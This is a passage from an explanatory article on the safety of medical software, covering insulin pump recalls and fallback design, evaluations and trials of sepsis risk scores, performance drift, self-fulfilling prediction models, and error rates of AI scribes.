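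Those 1.8 units would lower his glucose by a further 90 mg/dL, from 110 towards 20, a level at which people lose consciousness and can die. The actual fall would be slower and less certain, because insulin takes hours to act fully and the pump could cut his background dose once his readings fell. A low-glucose alarm would probably sound too, but he might be asleep, and the pump cannot remove insulin it has already delivered.

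A fault of this kind reached the market in 2025. According to the FDA's *Class 1 Device Recall Tandem Mobi Insulin Pump with Interoperable Technology* (2025), version 7.9 of Tandem's pump software miscalculated trends around a gap in sensor data if glucose was above 255 mg/dL at the start or end of the gap. The pump could then give too much or too little insulin. The agency traced the defect to a change in the software's design. The recall entry, Z-1520-2025, does not describe the faulty calculation, so the flat trend in the example is only one way such an error could arise.

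The entry covers 85 pumps. Tandem began phoning the affected customers on 28 February 2025 and told them to turn off the automatic dosing feature, Control-IQ+, at once. The small number of pumps suggests the company caught the defect early in the release.

In August 2025 Tandem began recalling pumps for another, more widespread overdose fault. When paired with Dexcom's G7 sensor, the pumps could give an unexpected automatic correction dose and cause low glucose (AI Analytics, *FDA recall Z-0232-2026*). RegDataLab's *Z-0232-2026 Class II Ongoing* lists 122,958 pumps. The FDA placed the recall in Class II, one level below the most serious. Recall classes depend on how likely and how severe the harm to a user is, so a Class II fault in 122,958 pumps may still cause more injuries in total than a Class I fault in 85.

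### Faults that stop delivery

Insulin pumps deliver only rapid-acting insulin. People who inject insulin usually also take a long-acting kind, which keeps working for about a day if they miss a dose. Pump wearers have no such reserve, so when the pump stops, their glucose starts to climb within hours and ketoacidosis can follow.

In February 2024 Tandem released version 2.7 of its t:connect iPhone app, which displays pump data and gives limited control of the pump. The app could crash repeatedly, and the phone's operating system restarted it each time. The restarts increased Bluetooth traffic, which drained the pump's battery until the pump shut down and stopped delivering insulin, even though the dosing algorithm was sound. The FDA's *Tandem Diabetes Care, Inc. Recalls Version 2.7 of the Apple iOS t:connect* lists 85,863 devices and 224 reported injuries by 15 April 2024, with no deaths.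 Tandem's first correction did not fully work. In August it warned that batteries might still be draining under version 2.7.1, and it released another update eleven days later.

Safety checks have also stopped pumps unnecessarily. Tandem's Mobi pump has a motor that vibrates to alert the wearer, separate from the mechanism that delivers insulin. The software regularly measures the current through the vibration motor, and some versions wrongly detected a failure. The pump then stopped delivering insulin and disconnected from the glucose sensor and the phone app. Tandem had reported four serious injuries by 4 November 2025, according to the FDA's *Insulin Pump Correction*.

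A larger recall followed a year later. Some Mobi pumps gave false alarms for a blockage (occlusion) in the insulin's path, then suspended insulin until the wearer acknowledged the alarm and restarted delivery. Recall Atlas' *Tandem Mobi Insulin Pump recall (Nov 2026)* (2026), which copies the FDA's database, dates the Class I entry to 11 November. Tandem had reported 1,248 serious injuries and no deaths by 28 October, according to Newsroom America's *FDA* (2026), an account of the agency's notice. Tandem is removing certain pumps and has given new instructions to owners of the rest.

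False alarms of this kind are hard to eliminate. A real blockage also stops the insulin, so a pump that never raised the alarm would leave wearers untreated without warning. The alarm does little harm if the wearer responds within minutes, but a wearer who sleeps through it, or who has heard several false ones that week, may go without insulin for most of a night.

Another Tandem fault led to a Class I recall in September 2025, according to Recall Atlas. The speakers in t:slim X2 pumps could fail, silencing audible alerts and stopping insulin delivery. The FDA advised people with Dexcom sensors to use the Dexcom phone app as a second source of glucose alarms, and Tandem promised software that would detect a failing speaker earlier and keep the pump vibrating.

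In these recalls, the large injury counts came from faults that stopped insulin delivery, but this does not establish that those faults are more dangerous per event than overdoses. The counts come from the manufacturer's reports, the recalls covered different numbers of people for different lengths of time, and an injury from low glucose may look like the ordinary course of diabetes. Also, someone whose pump has stopped usually has some hours to notice and inject insulin, whereas someone with severe low glucose from an overdose may already be too confused to eat.

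### What happens when readings go missing

Before testing a controller on people, developers can test it on virtual patients, which are computer models of how different bodies respond to food and insulin. Zhang and colleagues tested a controller of the type described above on ten virtual adults and adolescents, then repeated the test with four kinds of disturbance. For each, they reported the average across all the patients and the average for the 20% of patients whose glucose was below 70 mg/dL for the most time.

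| Condition | Time from 70 to 180 mg/dL, average | Time below 70 mg/dL, average | Time below 70 mg/dL, worst-affected fifth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal operation | 77.6% | 3.8% | 11.0% |
| Random error in sensor readings | 77.6% | 6.8% | 30.5% |
| Random error in the dose delivered | 72.6% | 10.3% | 24.0% |
| Insulin delivered one cycle late | 72.7% | 8.6% | 34.0% |
| 5% of sensor readings missing | 72.3% | 9.2% | 37.4% |

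Under normal operation, the average patient met the usual clinical goal of spending less than 4% of the time with glucose below 70 mg/dL. The worst-affected patients spent 11.0% of the time there, or more than two and a half hours a day. When 5% of readings were missing, about 14 of the 288 in a day, that rose to 37.4%, or about nine hours a day. Random sensor error nearly tripled the time the worst-affected group spent below 70 mg/dL but left average time in range at 77.6%, so a company that published only that average would have reported no problem.

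The controller already included measures to protect these patients. Its developers trained five versions of the glucose model and penalised plans on which the versions disagreed. They also simulated each plan with small disturbances and judged it by its worst results. Without these measures, the worst-affected patients would have spent 18.4% of the time with glucose below 70 mg/dL in normal operation and 45.1% when readings were missing.

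These percentages should not be applied to people who wear commercial pumps. A fifth of ten patients is only two, and the study did not prove that poor forecasts caused the extra low glucose, although that is the most likely explanation. The virtual patients followed set meal schedules, whereas a real wearer would hear an alarm and drink some juice. The missing readings were scattered at random, whereas a real sensor can drop out for half an hour. In a larger run with 30 virtual patients, adolescents did worst, at 5.8% on average and 16.9% in their worst-affected fifth. The general finding, that small losses of data can hurt a few patients badly while the average looks acceptable, is better supported than any of the figures.

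### Dose limits and fallback modes

A fixed limit on insulin doses is easy to check because the software only has to compare the proposed dose with a number, whatever the forecasting model has produced. Zhang and colleagues limit the dose to between 0 and 3.0 units in each cycle, and the change from one cycle to the next to no more than 0.75 units. The software replaces any dose outside these limits with the nearest one inside them. This guarantees that the pump will never receive a command outside the limits, but Zhang and colleagues state that it does not guarantee safe glucose.

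In the example of the 20-minute gap, the limit on change would cut the mistaken dose from 1.8 units to 0.75, if the previous dose was zero. The man's glucose would then fall to about 72 mg/dL, which is low but not dangerous. Five minutes later his glucose would be 185. If the software still calculated the trend as flat, it would calculate a total need of 1.5 units, subtract the 0.75 already given, and deliver the other 0.75. Both doses are within the limits, but together they would lower his glucose towards 35 mg/dL. The limit delays the rest of the mistaken dose by one cycle, which is enough only if the next reading or calculation is right.

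Doses that each stay within the limits can still add up to a lot of insulin. Starting from zero, a controller could obey both rules and deliver 31.5 units in an hour, while the virtual patients used about 46 units in a whole day. A cap on the total over several hours would prevent this, but it would also hold back insulin from someone who has eaten a large meal.

The limit on dose changes can even cause harm, because as published it also applies to decreases. If a controller has just given 3.0 units and then forecasts low glucose, it must still give 2.25, 1.5 and 0.75 units, a total of 4.5 more, before it can drop to zero. A safer rule would limit only increases and let the pump stop immediately.

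The same limits suit some people better than others because sensitivity to insulin varies. A dose of 0.75 units lowers glucose by about 38 mg/dL in the hypothetical adults above, but it would lower glucose by 150 mg/dL in a small child whose glucose falls by 200 mg/dL per unit. In the simulation, the limits altered every dose the planner proposed, by 1.7 units on average, which suggests that the planner and the limits were badly matched. When the researchers set limits according to each virtual patient's sensitivity to insulin, the share of altered doses fell to 72% and average time below 70 mg/dL fell from 3.8% to 3.2%. This gain is modest, and nobody has tested the approach in people.

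A fallback mode takes over when the automatic system lacks reliable data or has a known fault. In Tandem's gap recall, customers who turned off Control-IQ+ still received insulin according to a profile programmed in advance. This background dose does not depend on glucose trends, so a misread gap cannot change it, and the pump would not have given the man in the example the 1.8-unit correction. However, the pump also would not lower the programmed rate if he skipped lunch or went running and his glucose fell, or raise it if he fell ill and needed more insulin.

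The other simple fallback, stopping the insulin, protects against an overdose and is the right response to a forecast of low glucose, but after several hours it causes the same harm as the false blockage alarms. Unlike a lift, which can stop safely between floors, an insulin pump has no state that stays safe for long, because both a fixed dose and no dose can injure the wearer. A designer can at best choose the fallback that gives the wearer the most time to respond and make sure that the alarm wakes them.

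Software fallbacks do not work when a pump's battery is flat, so Tandem tells wearers in its recall notices to carry backup supplies. Anyone whose pump has failed has to inject insulin and test their blood sugar by hand. Restarting automatic dosing then needs care, because the software does not count the injected insulin when it calculates the next dose.

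## Hospital risk scores and alarms

Hospitals use software more often to warn staff than to treat patients. The software computes a risk score from a patient's record and, when the score passes a cut-off, alerts a nurse or doctor to check the patient. The best-known use is for sepsis, a leading cause of death in US hospitals. Early treatment saves lives, but the first signs, such as a fast pulse or mild confusion, have many other causes.

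### What the score uses and what an alarm triggers

Epic Systems, a US supplier of medical record software to hospitals, sells the Epic Sepsis Model, which may be the most widely used machine learning model in healthcare. According to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026), the current version, version 2, uses 66 inputs, including the patient's age, diagnoses, laboratory results, vital signs, medicines, procedures and routine nursing assessments. The model combines many small decision trees. Each tree sorts patients with a few yes-or-no questions, such as whether the pulse is above a certain rate, and corrects some of the error left by the trees before it.

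The software gives each adult in the emergency department or on a ward a new score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes. A higher score means a higher risk of sepsis, but a score of 60 does not mean a 60% chance.

Each health system sets its own cut-off score. When a patient's score rises above it, an alert in the medical record prompts staff to consider sepsis. A nurse may recheck the patient's vital signs, and a doctor may order blood cultures and a lactate test, then start fluids and antibiotics before the results are back. The software only alerts staff, so a false alarm does harm only through their response, for example if they give antibiotics to someone who doesn't need them or leave another patient to answer the alert.

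### Version 1

Epic released version 1 of its sepsis prediction model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals installed it. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) summarises several outside tests in which it did poorly. Andrew Wong and others reported in 2021 that its AUROC was 0.63, that it missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis (33% sensitivity), and that about seven in eight of the patients it flagged did not have sepsis (12% positive predictive value).

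Kamran and colleagues found an AUROC of 0.62, which fell to 0.47, slightly worse than chance, when they counted only the scores from before treatment began. Version 1 used antibiotic orders as an input, so its score could rise because a doctor already suspected an infection, and the doctor would learn nothing new from an alarm at that point.

Epic released version 2 in November 2022. A health system can train it on data from its own past patients before switching it on. In August 2025, Epic reported that 95 organisations with 731 hospitals used version 2 and more than 100 organisations still used version 1.

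### Version 2 at four health systems

*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, February 2026) is the largest outside test of version 2. It covered 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems, each of which had trained the model on its own records. The researchers set the cut-off at each site so that the model flagged 60% of sepsis patients before their sepsis began. Version 2 did better than version 1 at every site and on every measure.

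| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visits with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Cut-off that gives 60% sensitivity | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Specificity | 83% | 88% | 94% | 96% |
| Positive predictive value, whole visit | 0.13 | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Positive predictive value, sepsis within 4 hours | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
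| Median warning before sepsis, in hours | 7.3 | 10.3 | 1.9 | 4.2 |

The positive predictive value follows from the other figures:

PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

For Michigan this gives:

(0.60 × 0.041) ÷ (0.60 × 0.041 + 0.17 × 0.959) = 0.0246 ÷ 0.1876 = 0.13

Of every 1,000 patients at the Michigan hospital, 41 had sepsis, and the model flagged about 25 of them. It also flagged about 163 (17%) of the other 959. At this cut-off, the hospital would have had about 51 newly flagged patients a day during the four-month study, about seven of whom would have developed sepsis.

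How often the model's flags are right can depend more on prevalence than on AUROC. Its AUROC was highest at MetroHealth, a hospital in Cleveland, but sepsis was so rare there that only one flag in five was right. In Oregon, the AUROC was lower, but sepsis was three and a half times as common and the flags were right more often.

A hospital cannot copy its settings from another. To catch 60% of cases, Michigan needed a cut-off of 14 and Emory needed 37. Michigan would have caught fewer than 60% with Emory's cut-off, and Emory would have had many more false alarms with Michigan's.

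The 60% sensitivity figure also excludes some patients. Version 2 gives unreliable scores in the first hour if no blood count is available, so the researchers left out people who met the criteria for sepsis during that hour. These patients made up 30.1% of all sepsis cases in Michigan, and counting them as missed lowers sensitivity there to about 42%. The drop may matter less than it seems, because many of them were probably visibly ill when they arrived.

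The model works best where patients differ most from one another. Dutta and colleagues ran version 2 on 198,494 visits to Mass General Brigham hospitals in the Boston area without showing its scores to staff. For predicting sepsis within eight hours, its AUROC was 0.90 in the emergency department, 0.82 on wards and 0.76 in intensive care, where nearly everyone has abnormal readings. This difference between settings may also explain why the model did better at Emory and MetroHealth, where most sepsis began in the emergency department, than at Michigan and Oregon.

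### What counts as sepsis

No single test confirms sepsis, so researchers identify it by applying a definition to patient records. Dutta and colleagues scored the same predictions against three definitions. The AUROC was 0.94 under the definition that US hospitals use for quality reporting, 0.89 under Sepsis-3, which is common in research, and 0.85 under the definition that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention uses for surveillance. The share of visits with sepsis ranged from 1.2% to 2.9%, depending on the definition. A vendor could therefore improve its published results by choosing a different definition, without changing the software.

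Wong and colleagues used Sepsis-3, which counts only patients for whom doctors ordered cultures and gave antibiotics, so patients whose sepsis nobody noticed count as not having it. A false alarm can also be counted as correct if it leads a doctor to order both for someone who did not need them. The four health systems recorded about as much sepsis after they introduced version 2 as before, so false alarms of this kind probably had little effect on the results.

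A useful alarm also has to come before staff suspect sepsis. When Wong and colleagues counted only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, cultures or lactate, the AUROC was still 0.80 to 0.90, and the median warning time was 1.4 to 7.1 hours. Version 1 had failed this test. The median covers only patients the model caught, and it does not measure whether staff used the time.

### Scoring each stay and scoring each prediction

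Wong and colleagues report two ranges of positive predictive value for the same model, 0.13 to 0.26 and 0.02 to 0.04. The higher range is the proportion of patients with any score above the cut-off who developed sepsis later in their stay. For the lower range, each 15-minute score is a separate prediction, and the value is the proportion of scores above the cut-off that were followed by sepsis within four hours. By the second method, staff would see between 24 and 69 high scores for each correct one.

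A hypothetical ward with two patients, each scored every 15 minutes, shows why a model's positive predictive value can be higher per stay than per prediction. The first patient scores above the cut-off for ten hours on her first day, producing 40 high scores, and recovers. On the fifth day her score rises again, and she develops sepsis after three hours and 12 more high scores. The second patient has 20 high scores over five hours and never develops sepsis. Per stay, the model flagged two patients and one developed sepsis, a positive predictive value of 50%. Per prediction, only 12 of the 72 high scores were followed by sepsis within eight hours, or 17%.

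Tuttle and colleagues calculated results both per stay and per prediction for 31,951 stays at three hospitals in the Boston area. Per stay, the AUROC was 0.86 and there were six false alerts for each true one. Per prediction, the AUROC was 0.62 and there were 24 false alerts for each true one.

They argue that the per-stay method overstates a model's performance. For patients with sepsis, it used the highest score in the eight hours before onset, which left out earlier false alarms. Clinicians can't choose that window in practice because they don't know when sepsis will begin. For other patients, it used the highest score of the whole stay, but those stays were short (a median of 4.7 hours, against 6.8 days for patients with sepsis), which left little time for false alarms.

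The AUROC of 0.62 may underestimate the model's performance at hospitals that train it on their own patients, because the three hospitals used the version Epic supplies to everyone. Per-prediction AUROCs were higher at sites that had trained it, at 0.75 to 0.86 in Wong and colleagues' study and 0.84 in Dutta and colleagues'. Tuttle and colleagues also used a different method. They calculated the AUROC separately for each hour after admission and averaged the results, so the model's score did not benefit from most sepsis appearing soon after arrival.

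A hospital that wants a daily list of patients to watch can use the per-stay figures, but a nurse deciding whether to leave one patient and go to another needs to know how likely sepsis is in the next few hours.

### Muting repeated alarms

Repeated alerts wear staff out, so many hospitals mute them for some hours after the first. Wong and colleagues simulated an eight-hour mute and found that it greatly reduced the number of alerts, but most of the remaining ones were still wrong.

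Muting can also suppress a correct alarm. Suppose a patient's score passes the cut-off at 8 a.m. because of pain after surgery, and a nurse rightly dismisses the alert. The software then sends no more alerts until 4 p.m. If an infection begins at noon and leads to sepsis at 3 p.m., staff get no warning. When Tuttle and colleagues added an eight-hour mute to their per-prediction test, the AUROC fell from 0.62 to 0.53, close to chance. They think this happened because patients who later develop sepsis often set off false alarms early in their stay.

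### Trials of warning systems

An accurate score helps a patient only if staff act on it in time and the treatment works. Few studies have tested every step from score to outcome. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention*, a 2025 review, found that only three of 11 studies of machine learning alerts for sepsis measured what happened to patients. No randomised trial has yet shown whether version 2 of Epic's model reduces deaths.

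SCREEN, the largest randomised trial of sepsis alerts, used a much simpler rule. Arabi, Alsaawi and colleagues (2024), in *Electronic Sepsis Screening Among Patients Admitted to Hospital Wards*, tested it on 60,055 patients at five hospitals in Saudi Arabia. An alert appeared if a patient had at least two of three signs within 12 hours: fast breathing, low blood pressure and an altered mental state. Every ward began without visible alerts, and groups of wards switched to them at random times (a stepped-wedge design).

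Of the patients on wards with alerts, 3.2% died in hospital within 90 days, against 3.1% on wards without. But after the researchers adjusted for the ward and the time period, the risk of death was 15% lower with alerts (relative risk 0.85, 95% confidence interval 0.77 to 0.93). The adjustment matters because the trial ran from October 2019 to July 2021 and, by design, wards with alerts were mostly studied later. More of their patients also had Covid on admission (11.8% against 5.2%). If the adjusted figure is right, about 3.7% of the patients on wards with alerts would have died without them. The true benefit could be smaller or larger if the statistical model did not fully capture the changes during the pandemic.

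Critical Care Reviews, which summarises trials for intensive care staff, reports mixed effects. Among patients who set off an alert, 14.4% received intravenous fluids within 12 hours, compared with 6.8% of those whose alert was hidden. Fewer patients on wards with alerts needed drugs to raise their blood pressure, but more had emergency calls for cardiac arrest (adjusted odds ratio 1.24), started dialysis or a similar kidney treatment (1.20) or caught *Clostridioides difficile* (1.30), a bowel infection that often follows antibiotics. Admissions to intensive care and use of ventilators did not differ significantly.

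The article concluded that screening reduced deaths. A physician writing in Sensible Medicine criticised this conclusion for omitting that the unadjusted difference was almost zero and that the study counted only deaths in hospital, so a patient who went home and died a week later counted as a survivor.

The most favourable trial tested CONCERN, which predicts deterioration of any kind. Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives* explains that CONCERN calculates an hourly score from nurses' record-keeping, such as how often and at what times they check a patient. A worried nurse tends to check more often, so the rest of the team can see that concern in the score. Similarly, the decision to order a blood test can predict death better than the test's result.

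In *Multisite Pragmatic Cluster-Randomized Controlled Trial of the CONCERN Early Warning System*, Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned hospital units to CONCERN or usual care for a year and recorded 60,893 hospital stays. The risk of death was 35.6% lower with CONCERN (hazard ratio 0.644, 95% confidence interval 0.532 to 0.778). According to NEJM Journal Watch, 0.55% of patients died in hospital with CONCERN, compared with 0.95% under usual care, or one fewer death for every 250 patients. Stays were also shorter. Unplanned transfers to intensive care rose by 24.9%, perhaps because staff noticed problems sooner and moved patients while treatment could still help.

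The CONCERN trial provides stronger evidence than SCREEN because both groups were treated over the same period. The effect is surprisingly large for software that only displays a risk category of low, increased or high. The team that developed CONCERN ran the trial, and the result needs repeating elsewhere, especially since nurses' record-keeping habits differ between hospitals.

*Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, a 2026 review, describes two smaller trials that measured how quickly patients with sepsis got treatment. In a US emergency department with 598 sepsis patients, an alert that also notified a pharmacist cut the median time to antibiotics from 3.0 to 2.3 hours, and patients spent more of the next 28 days alive and out of hospital (a median of 24.1 days, compared with 22.5). In a Thai hospital, 68.4% of patients received antibiotics within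 an hour with a machine learning alert, compared with 60.1% without one, but the median time fell only from 50 to 46 minutes.

Earlier randomised trials of real-time deterioration alerts on wards found no significant difference in outcomes. Studies without random assignment tend to report better results, but there are two common reasons to doubt them.

- **Which patients staff respond to.** A study of the warning system TREWS covered more than 590,000 patients. Mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower when clinicians acted on an alert within three hours than when they did not, according to *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine* (2025). Clinicians may respond faster to patients whose sepsis is easy to recognise and treat, so some of the gap could exist without any alert.
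- **Which patients get the diagnosis.** Cull and colleagues found 44% lower odds of death among sepsis patients after one hospital introduced alerts based on Epic's model. Suppose 20 of 100 diagnosed patients die. If alerts lead staff to diagnose 50 more mild cases and none of those patients dies, mortality falls from 20% to 13%, although the same 20 people have died.

Together, the trials support the claim that alerts speed up treatment. CONCERN is good evidence that a warning system can also reduce deaths, but it doesn't show that a different score in a different hospital would do the same.

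### Drift in a national risk score

A score can also become less useful after a hospital has tested it. The US Veterans Health Administration uses the Care Assessment Needs score for more than five million veterans in primary care. The score ranks each person from 0 to 99 by their estimated risk of being admitted to hospital or dying within 90 days. Developers trained it on data from 2016. In *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, Kolla, Linn and colleagues (2025) measured outcomes for the patients the score ranked in the top tenth.

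Between the 2016 and 2020 scores, the positive predictive value fell from 18.3% to 14.3%. False positives rose by an estimated 18,288, on top of roughly 450,000 a year. The AUROC stayed about the same, so a hospital monitoring only that number would have missed these changes.

Counting per 1,000 veterans shows what changed:

| Per 1,000 veterans | 2016 scores | 2020 scores |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 100 | 100 |
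| Went into hospital or died | 38 | 30 |
| Of these, flagged | 18 | 14 |
| Sensitivity | 48% | 48% |

The score caught the same share of cases in both years, but there were fewer cases in 2020. Because it always flags the top tenth of people, a larger share of its flags that year were false positives, which explains nearly all of the fall in positive predictive value. Even a perfect model that flagged 100 people in 2020 would have been right about only 30 of them.

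Most of the change came with the Covid pandemic, when many people stayed away from hospitals. Some of the veterans counted as false positives may have been just as ill as those admitted in 2016. Kolla and colleagues also found large shifts in 19 inputs, including clinic visits, telehealth and laboratory tests, but removing the shifted inputs from the model did not reduce the drift.

The drift also distorted a measure of care quality. The health service tracks the share of its high-risk veterans who see a palliative care team, which treats the symptoms of serious illness. That share barely changed, from 2.9% for the 2018 scores to 2.8% for the 2020 scores. But among the high-risk veterans who had such a visit, the proportion who neither went into hospital nor died in the next 90 days rose from 61.2% to 69.1%.

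The remedy depends on the kind of drift. Recalibration adjusts the predicted risks to match recent outcomes without changing how patients are ranked, so it would leave the same veterans in the top tenth. Retraining gives the inputs new weights and can change the ranking. The model still ranked patients about as well as before, so a hospital with limited staff might do better to flag fewer people, even though it would miss more cases. Regular monitoring shows which of these is needed.

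### Predictions that make themselves come true

Covid changed the Veterans Health Administration's patients. A model can also change the patients it scores, because staff treat people differently once they have seen the prediction. Monitoring the model's accuracy can then be misleading.

In *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) analyse this mathematically. A model f predicts each patient's chance of an outcome, such as surviving six months, from a feature x. Doctors treat only patients whose prediction is above a threshold λ.

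- The model is **self-fulfilling** if its AUROC after doctors start using it is at least as high as before: AUROC<sub>after</sub> ≥ AUROC<sub>before</sub>.
- It is **harmful** to a group of patients if they do worse after its introduction than before. For a good outcome such as survival: P<sub>after</sub>(survive | x) < P<sub>before</sub>(survive | x).

A model can be both harmful and self-fulfilling. The proof assumes that doctors treated everyone or no one before using the model, that they treat only some patients afterward, and that the mix of patients stays the same. If the treatment helps every group and doctors reserve it for patients with a good outlook, the model is certain to be self-fulfilling, however accurate it was on past data.

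For example, a hospital might try to spare people with end-stage cancer the side effects of radiotherapy by giving it only to those whom a model expects to live longest. These patients have slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital would withhold treatment from the people it would have helped.

Illustrative numbers make the effect visible. Take 100 patients with slow-growing tumours and 100 with fast-growing ones. At first all 200 receive radiotherapy.

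| | Slow-growing: survive | Slow-growing: die | Fast-growing: survive | Fast-growing: die | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone treated | 60 | 40 | 40 | 60 | 0.60 |
| Only slow-growing treated | 60 | 40 | 20 | 80 | 0.71 |

Given a survivor and a person who died, the model ranks them correctly if the survivor had a slow-growing tumour and the other person had a fast-growing one. If both tumours were slow-growing or both were fast-growing, the pair is a tie and counts as half a correct ranking.

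- Before: 60 of 100 survivors had slow-growing tumours and 60 of 100 deaths were from fast-growing ones. The model is right in 0.60 × 0.60 = 0.36 of pairs and tied in 0.48, so the AUROC is 0.36 + 0.24 = 0.60.
- After: 60 of 80 survivors had slow-growing tumours and 80 of 120 deaths were from fast-growing ones. The model is right in 0.75 × 0.67 = 0.50 of pairs and tied in 0.42, so the AUROC is 0.50 + 0.21 = 0.71.

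Twenty more people have died, and the model looks better. Anyone who monitored only its AUROC would conclude that the introduction had gone well.

A calibration check, which compares predicted with actual rates, would find a problem here, because the model predicted 40% survival for the second group and only 20% survived. But the check can't show whether the change was good or bad. According to a second theorem in the paper, a model can stay well calibrated after its introduction only if treatment did not change, or changed only for patients on whom the treatment had no effect. A model that improves care therefore loses its calibration too.

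Retraining the model on the new data can make the harm permanent. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical hospital that offers ECMO, a machine that puts oxygen into the blood outside the body, only to patients with at least a 10% chance of survival. A model predicts a 9% chance for people with severe lung failure after a stem cell transplant, so the hospital refuses them ECMO and they die. After developers retrain the model on these deaths, it predicts 0%. If ECMO later improves enough to save such patients, the hospital will not find out, because it does not give them ECMO.

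All of these cases are thought experiments or simulations. The paper by van Amsterdam and colleagues used a single yes-or-no feature and assumed a hospital that had treated all patients alike, which real doctors never did. Their simulations show that the effect can occur without extreme numbers, but nobody has measured how often it happens in hospitals. It is most likely where doctors ration a treatment or withhold it as futile, because there a prediction of a poor outcome leads to less care.

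### Useful alarms that look inaccurate

A high sepsis score leads to more care. If that care prevents sepsis, the alarm looks false in the patient's record.

Suppose 60 of 1,000 ward patients will go into septic shock, a dangerous fall in blood pressure, unless someone intervenes. An alarm flags 100 patients, including 40 of the 60. In a silent test, where staff don't see the alerts, its positive predictive value is 40% and its sensitivity is 67%. Once the hospital switches the alarm on, staff give the flagged patients early fluids and drugs and prevent shock in 30 of the 40. Shock now occurs in 10 of the flagged patients and the 20 whom the alarm missed. The number of patients with shock has halved, but the alarm's measured positive predictive value has fallen to 10% and its sensitivity to 33%. If the hospital switched it off because of these figures, 30 more patients would go into shock.

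Vendors could use this effect to excuse any poor result, so it needs checking. Both Boston studies tested version 2 of Epic's model silently. Staff never saw the scores, so no alarm could have prevented anything. Tuttle and colleagues still found a positive predictive value of 14.5% per stay, and Dutta and colleagues found about 20% at 60% sensitivity. Both values are within the range that Wong and colleagues found with visible alerts, so prevention does not explain most of the model's false alarms.

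### Trials, comparison groups and causal models

To tell whether a prediction helps, a hospital needs to know what would have happened without it. The most reliable way to find out is a cluster-randomised trial, which randomly assigns whole wards or hospitals to use the model or go without it and compares how patients fare. In the radiotherapy example, the trial would show 100 survivors out of 200 in hospitals without the model and 80 in hospitals with it, whatever the AUROC. Comparing one hospital before and after it adopts the model is less reliable, because staffing, other treatments and the patients may change in the same period. Balcarcel and colleagues warn that trials are slow and expensive, and that the model or the patients may have changed by the time one ends.

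A cheaper method is to keep a comparison group after the model goes into use. The software calculates a score for everyone but hides the alerts for a few randomly chosen wards or patients. SCREEN did this on its control wards, and *Statistical analysis plan for the Steppedwedge Cluster Randomized trial* calls the hidden alerts "masked". Hospitals can then see how often the predicted event happens when nobody responds to an alert, which helps them separate drift from successful prevention. The separation is never perfect. On SCREEN's control wards, nurses acknowledged an alert for 12.2% of the patients who triggered one, although the alerts should have been hidden. Patients who moved between wards probably account for some of these cases. Hiding alerts is also hard to justify once there is good evidence that they save lives.

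An ordinary model estimates how a patient will do under whatever care similar patients received in the past. A causal model estimates how the patient will do with the treatment and without it, which researchers call "prediction under intervention". In the radiotherapy example, if slow-growing tumours do not respond at all, a causal model would estimate a 60% chance of survival for people with them, with or without radiotherapy. For people with fast-growing tumours, it would estimate a 40% chance with radiotherapy and 20% without. A doctor who saw these estimates would give radiotherapy to the people with fast-growing tumours.

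These models need data from large randomised trials of the treatment, or records that include every important reason why doctors treated some patients and not others. Hospital records rarely include all of these reasons. If doctors gave radiotherapy mainly to patients who looked strong enough to bear it, and did not record this, the model will overestimate how much radiotherapy improves survival, because some of the difference was due to the patients' strength.

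## Language models that advise, write records and prescribe

A hospital risk score reduces a patient's record to one number. Language models take in speech or written notes and produce text, so they can also draft a record or answer a patient's question. Their errors are harder to spot than a score's because an invented sentence reads like a true one. Health services and companies use them in four main ways, listed here from least to most independent.

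| Use | What goes in | What comes out | Who checks it | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing visit notes | A recording of the consultation | A draft note for the record | The clinician who signs the note | Invented or missing facts |
| Advising clinicians | The clinician's notes on the visit | Suggested diagnoses, tests and treatments | The clinician, who may ignore it | Unsafe advice that the clinician adopts |
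| Advising patients | The patient's own account, sometimes with medical records and wearable data | An explanation and a view on how soon to seek care | The patient | Reassurance in an emergency |
| Prescribing | The patient's answers and pharmacy records | A prescription | A physician, for every case or only a sample | A drug that is wrong for a reason the software never learned |

### Visit notes

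An AI scribe records and transcribes a consultation, then uses a language model to turn the transcript into a draft note. The clinician corrects and signs the note and remains responsible for it. Scribes are attractive because they can save time. *Transforming Cardiology with AI*, an account from a Dutch-speaking clinic, estimates that the clinic's scribe cut documentation time by about 30% per visit and let doctors look at their patients instead of a keyboard.

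Asgari and colleagues made one of the largest counts of errors, which *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* summarises. Clinicians checked 12,999 sentences from 18 experimental set-ups. The rate of invented content, which researchers call hallucination, was 1.47%, and the rate of omissions was 3.45%. The checkers judged 44% of the inventions serious enough to affect diagnosis or treatment. In a 30-sentence note where every sentence carried the same independent risk, the chance of at least one serious invention would be:

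1 − (1 − 0.0147 × 0.44)<sup>30</sup> = 0.18

In practice errors probably cluster in complicated visits, so fewer than 18% of notes would contain one and some would contain several.

Staff who use scribes notice these errors. *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology* reports on an outpatient trial in which 47% of the staff who answered a survey had seen invented content, including medicines, drug allergies and blood pressure readings that nobody had discussed. This is a share of staff, not of notes, so it does not conflict with the 1.47%. *Evaluating the Usability, Technical Performance, and Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Scribes* compared six products for primary care and found omissions in all of them.

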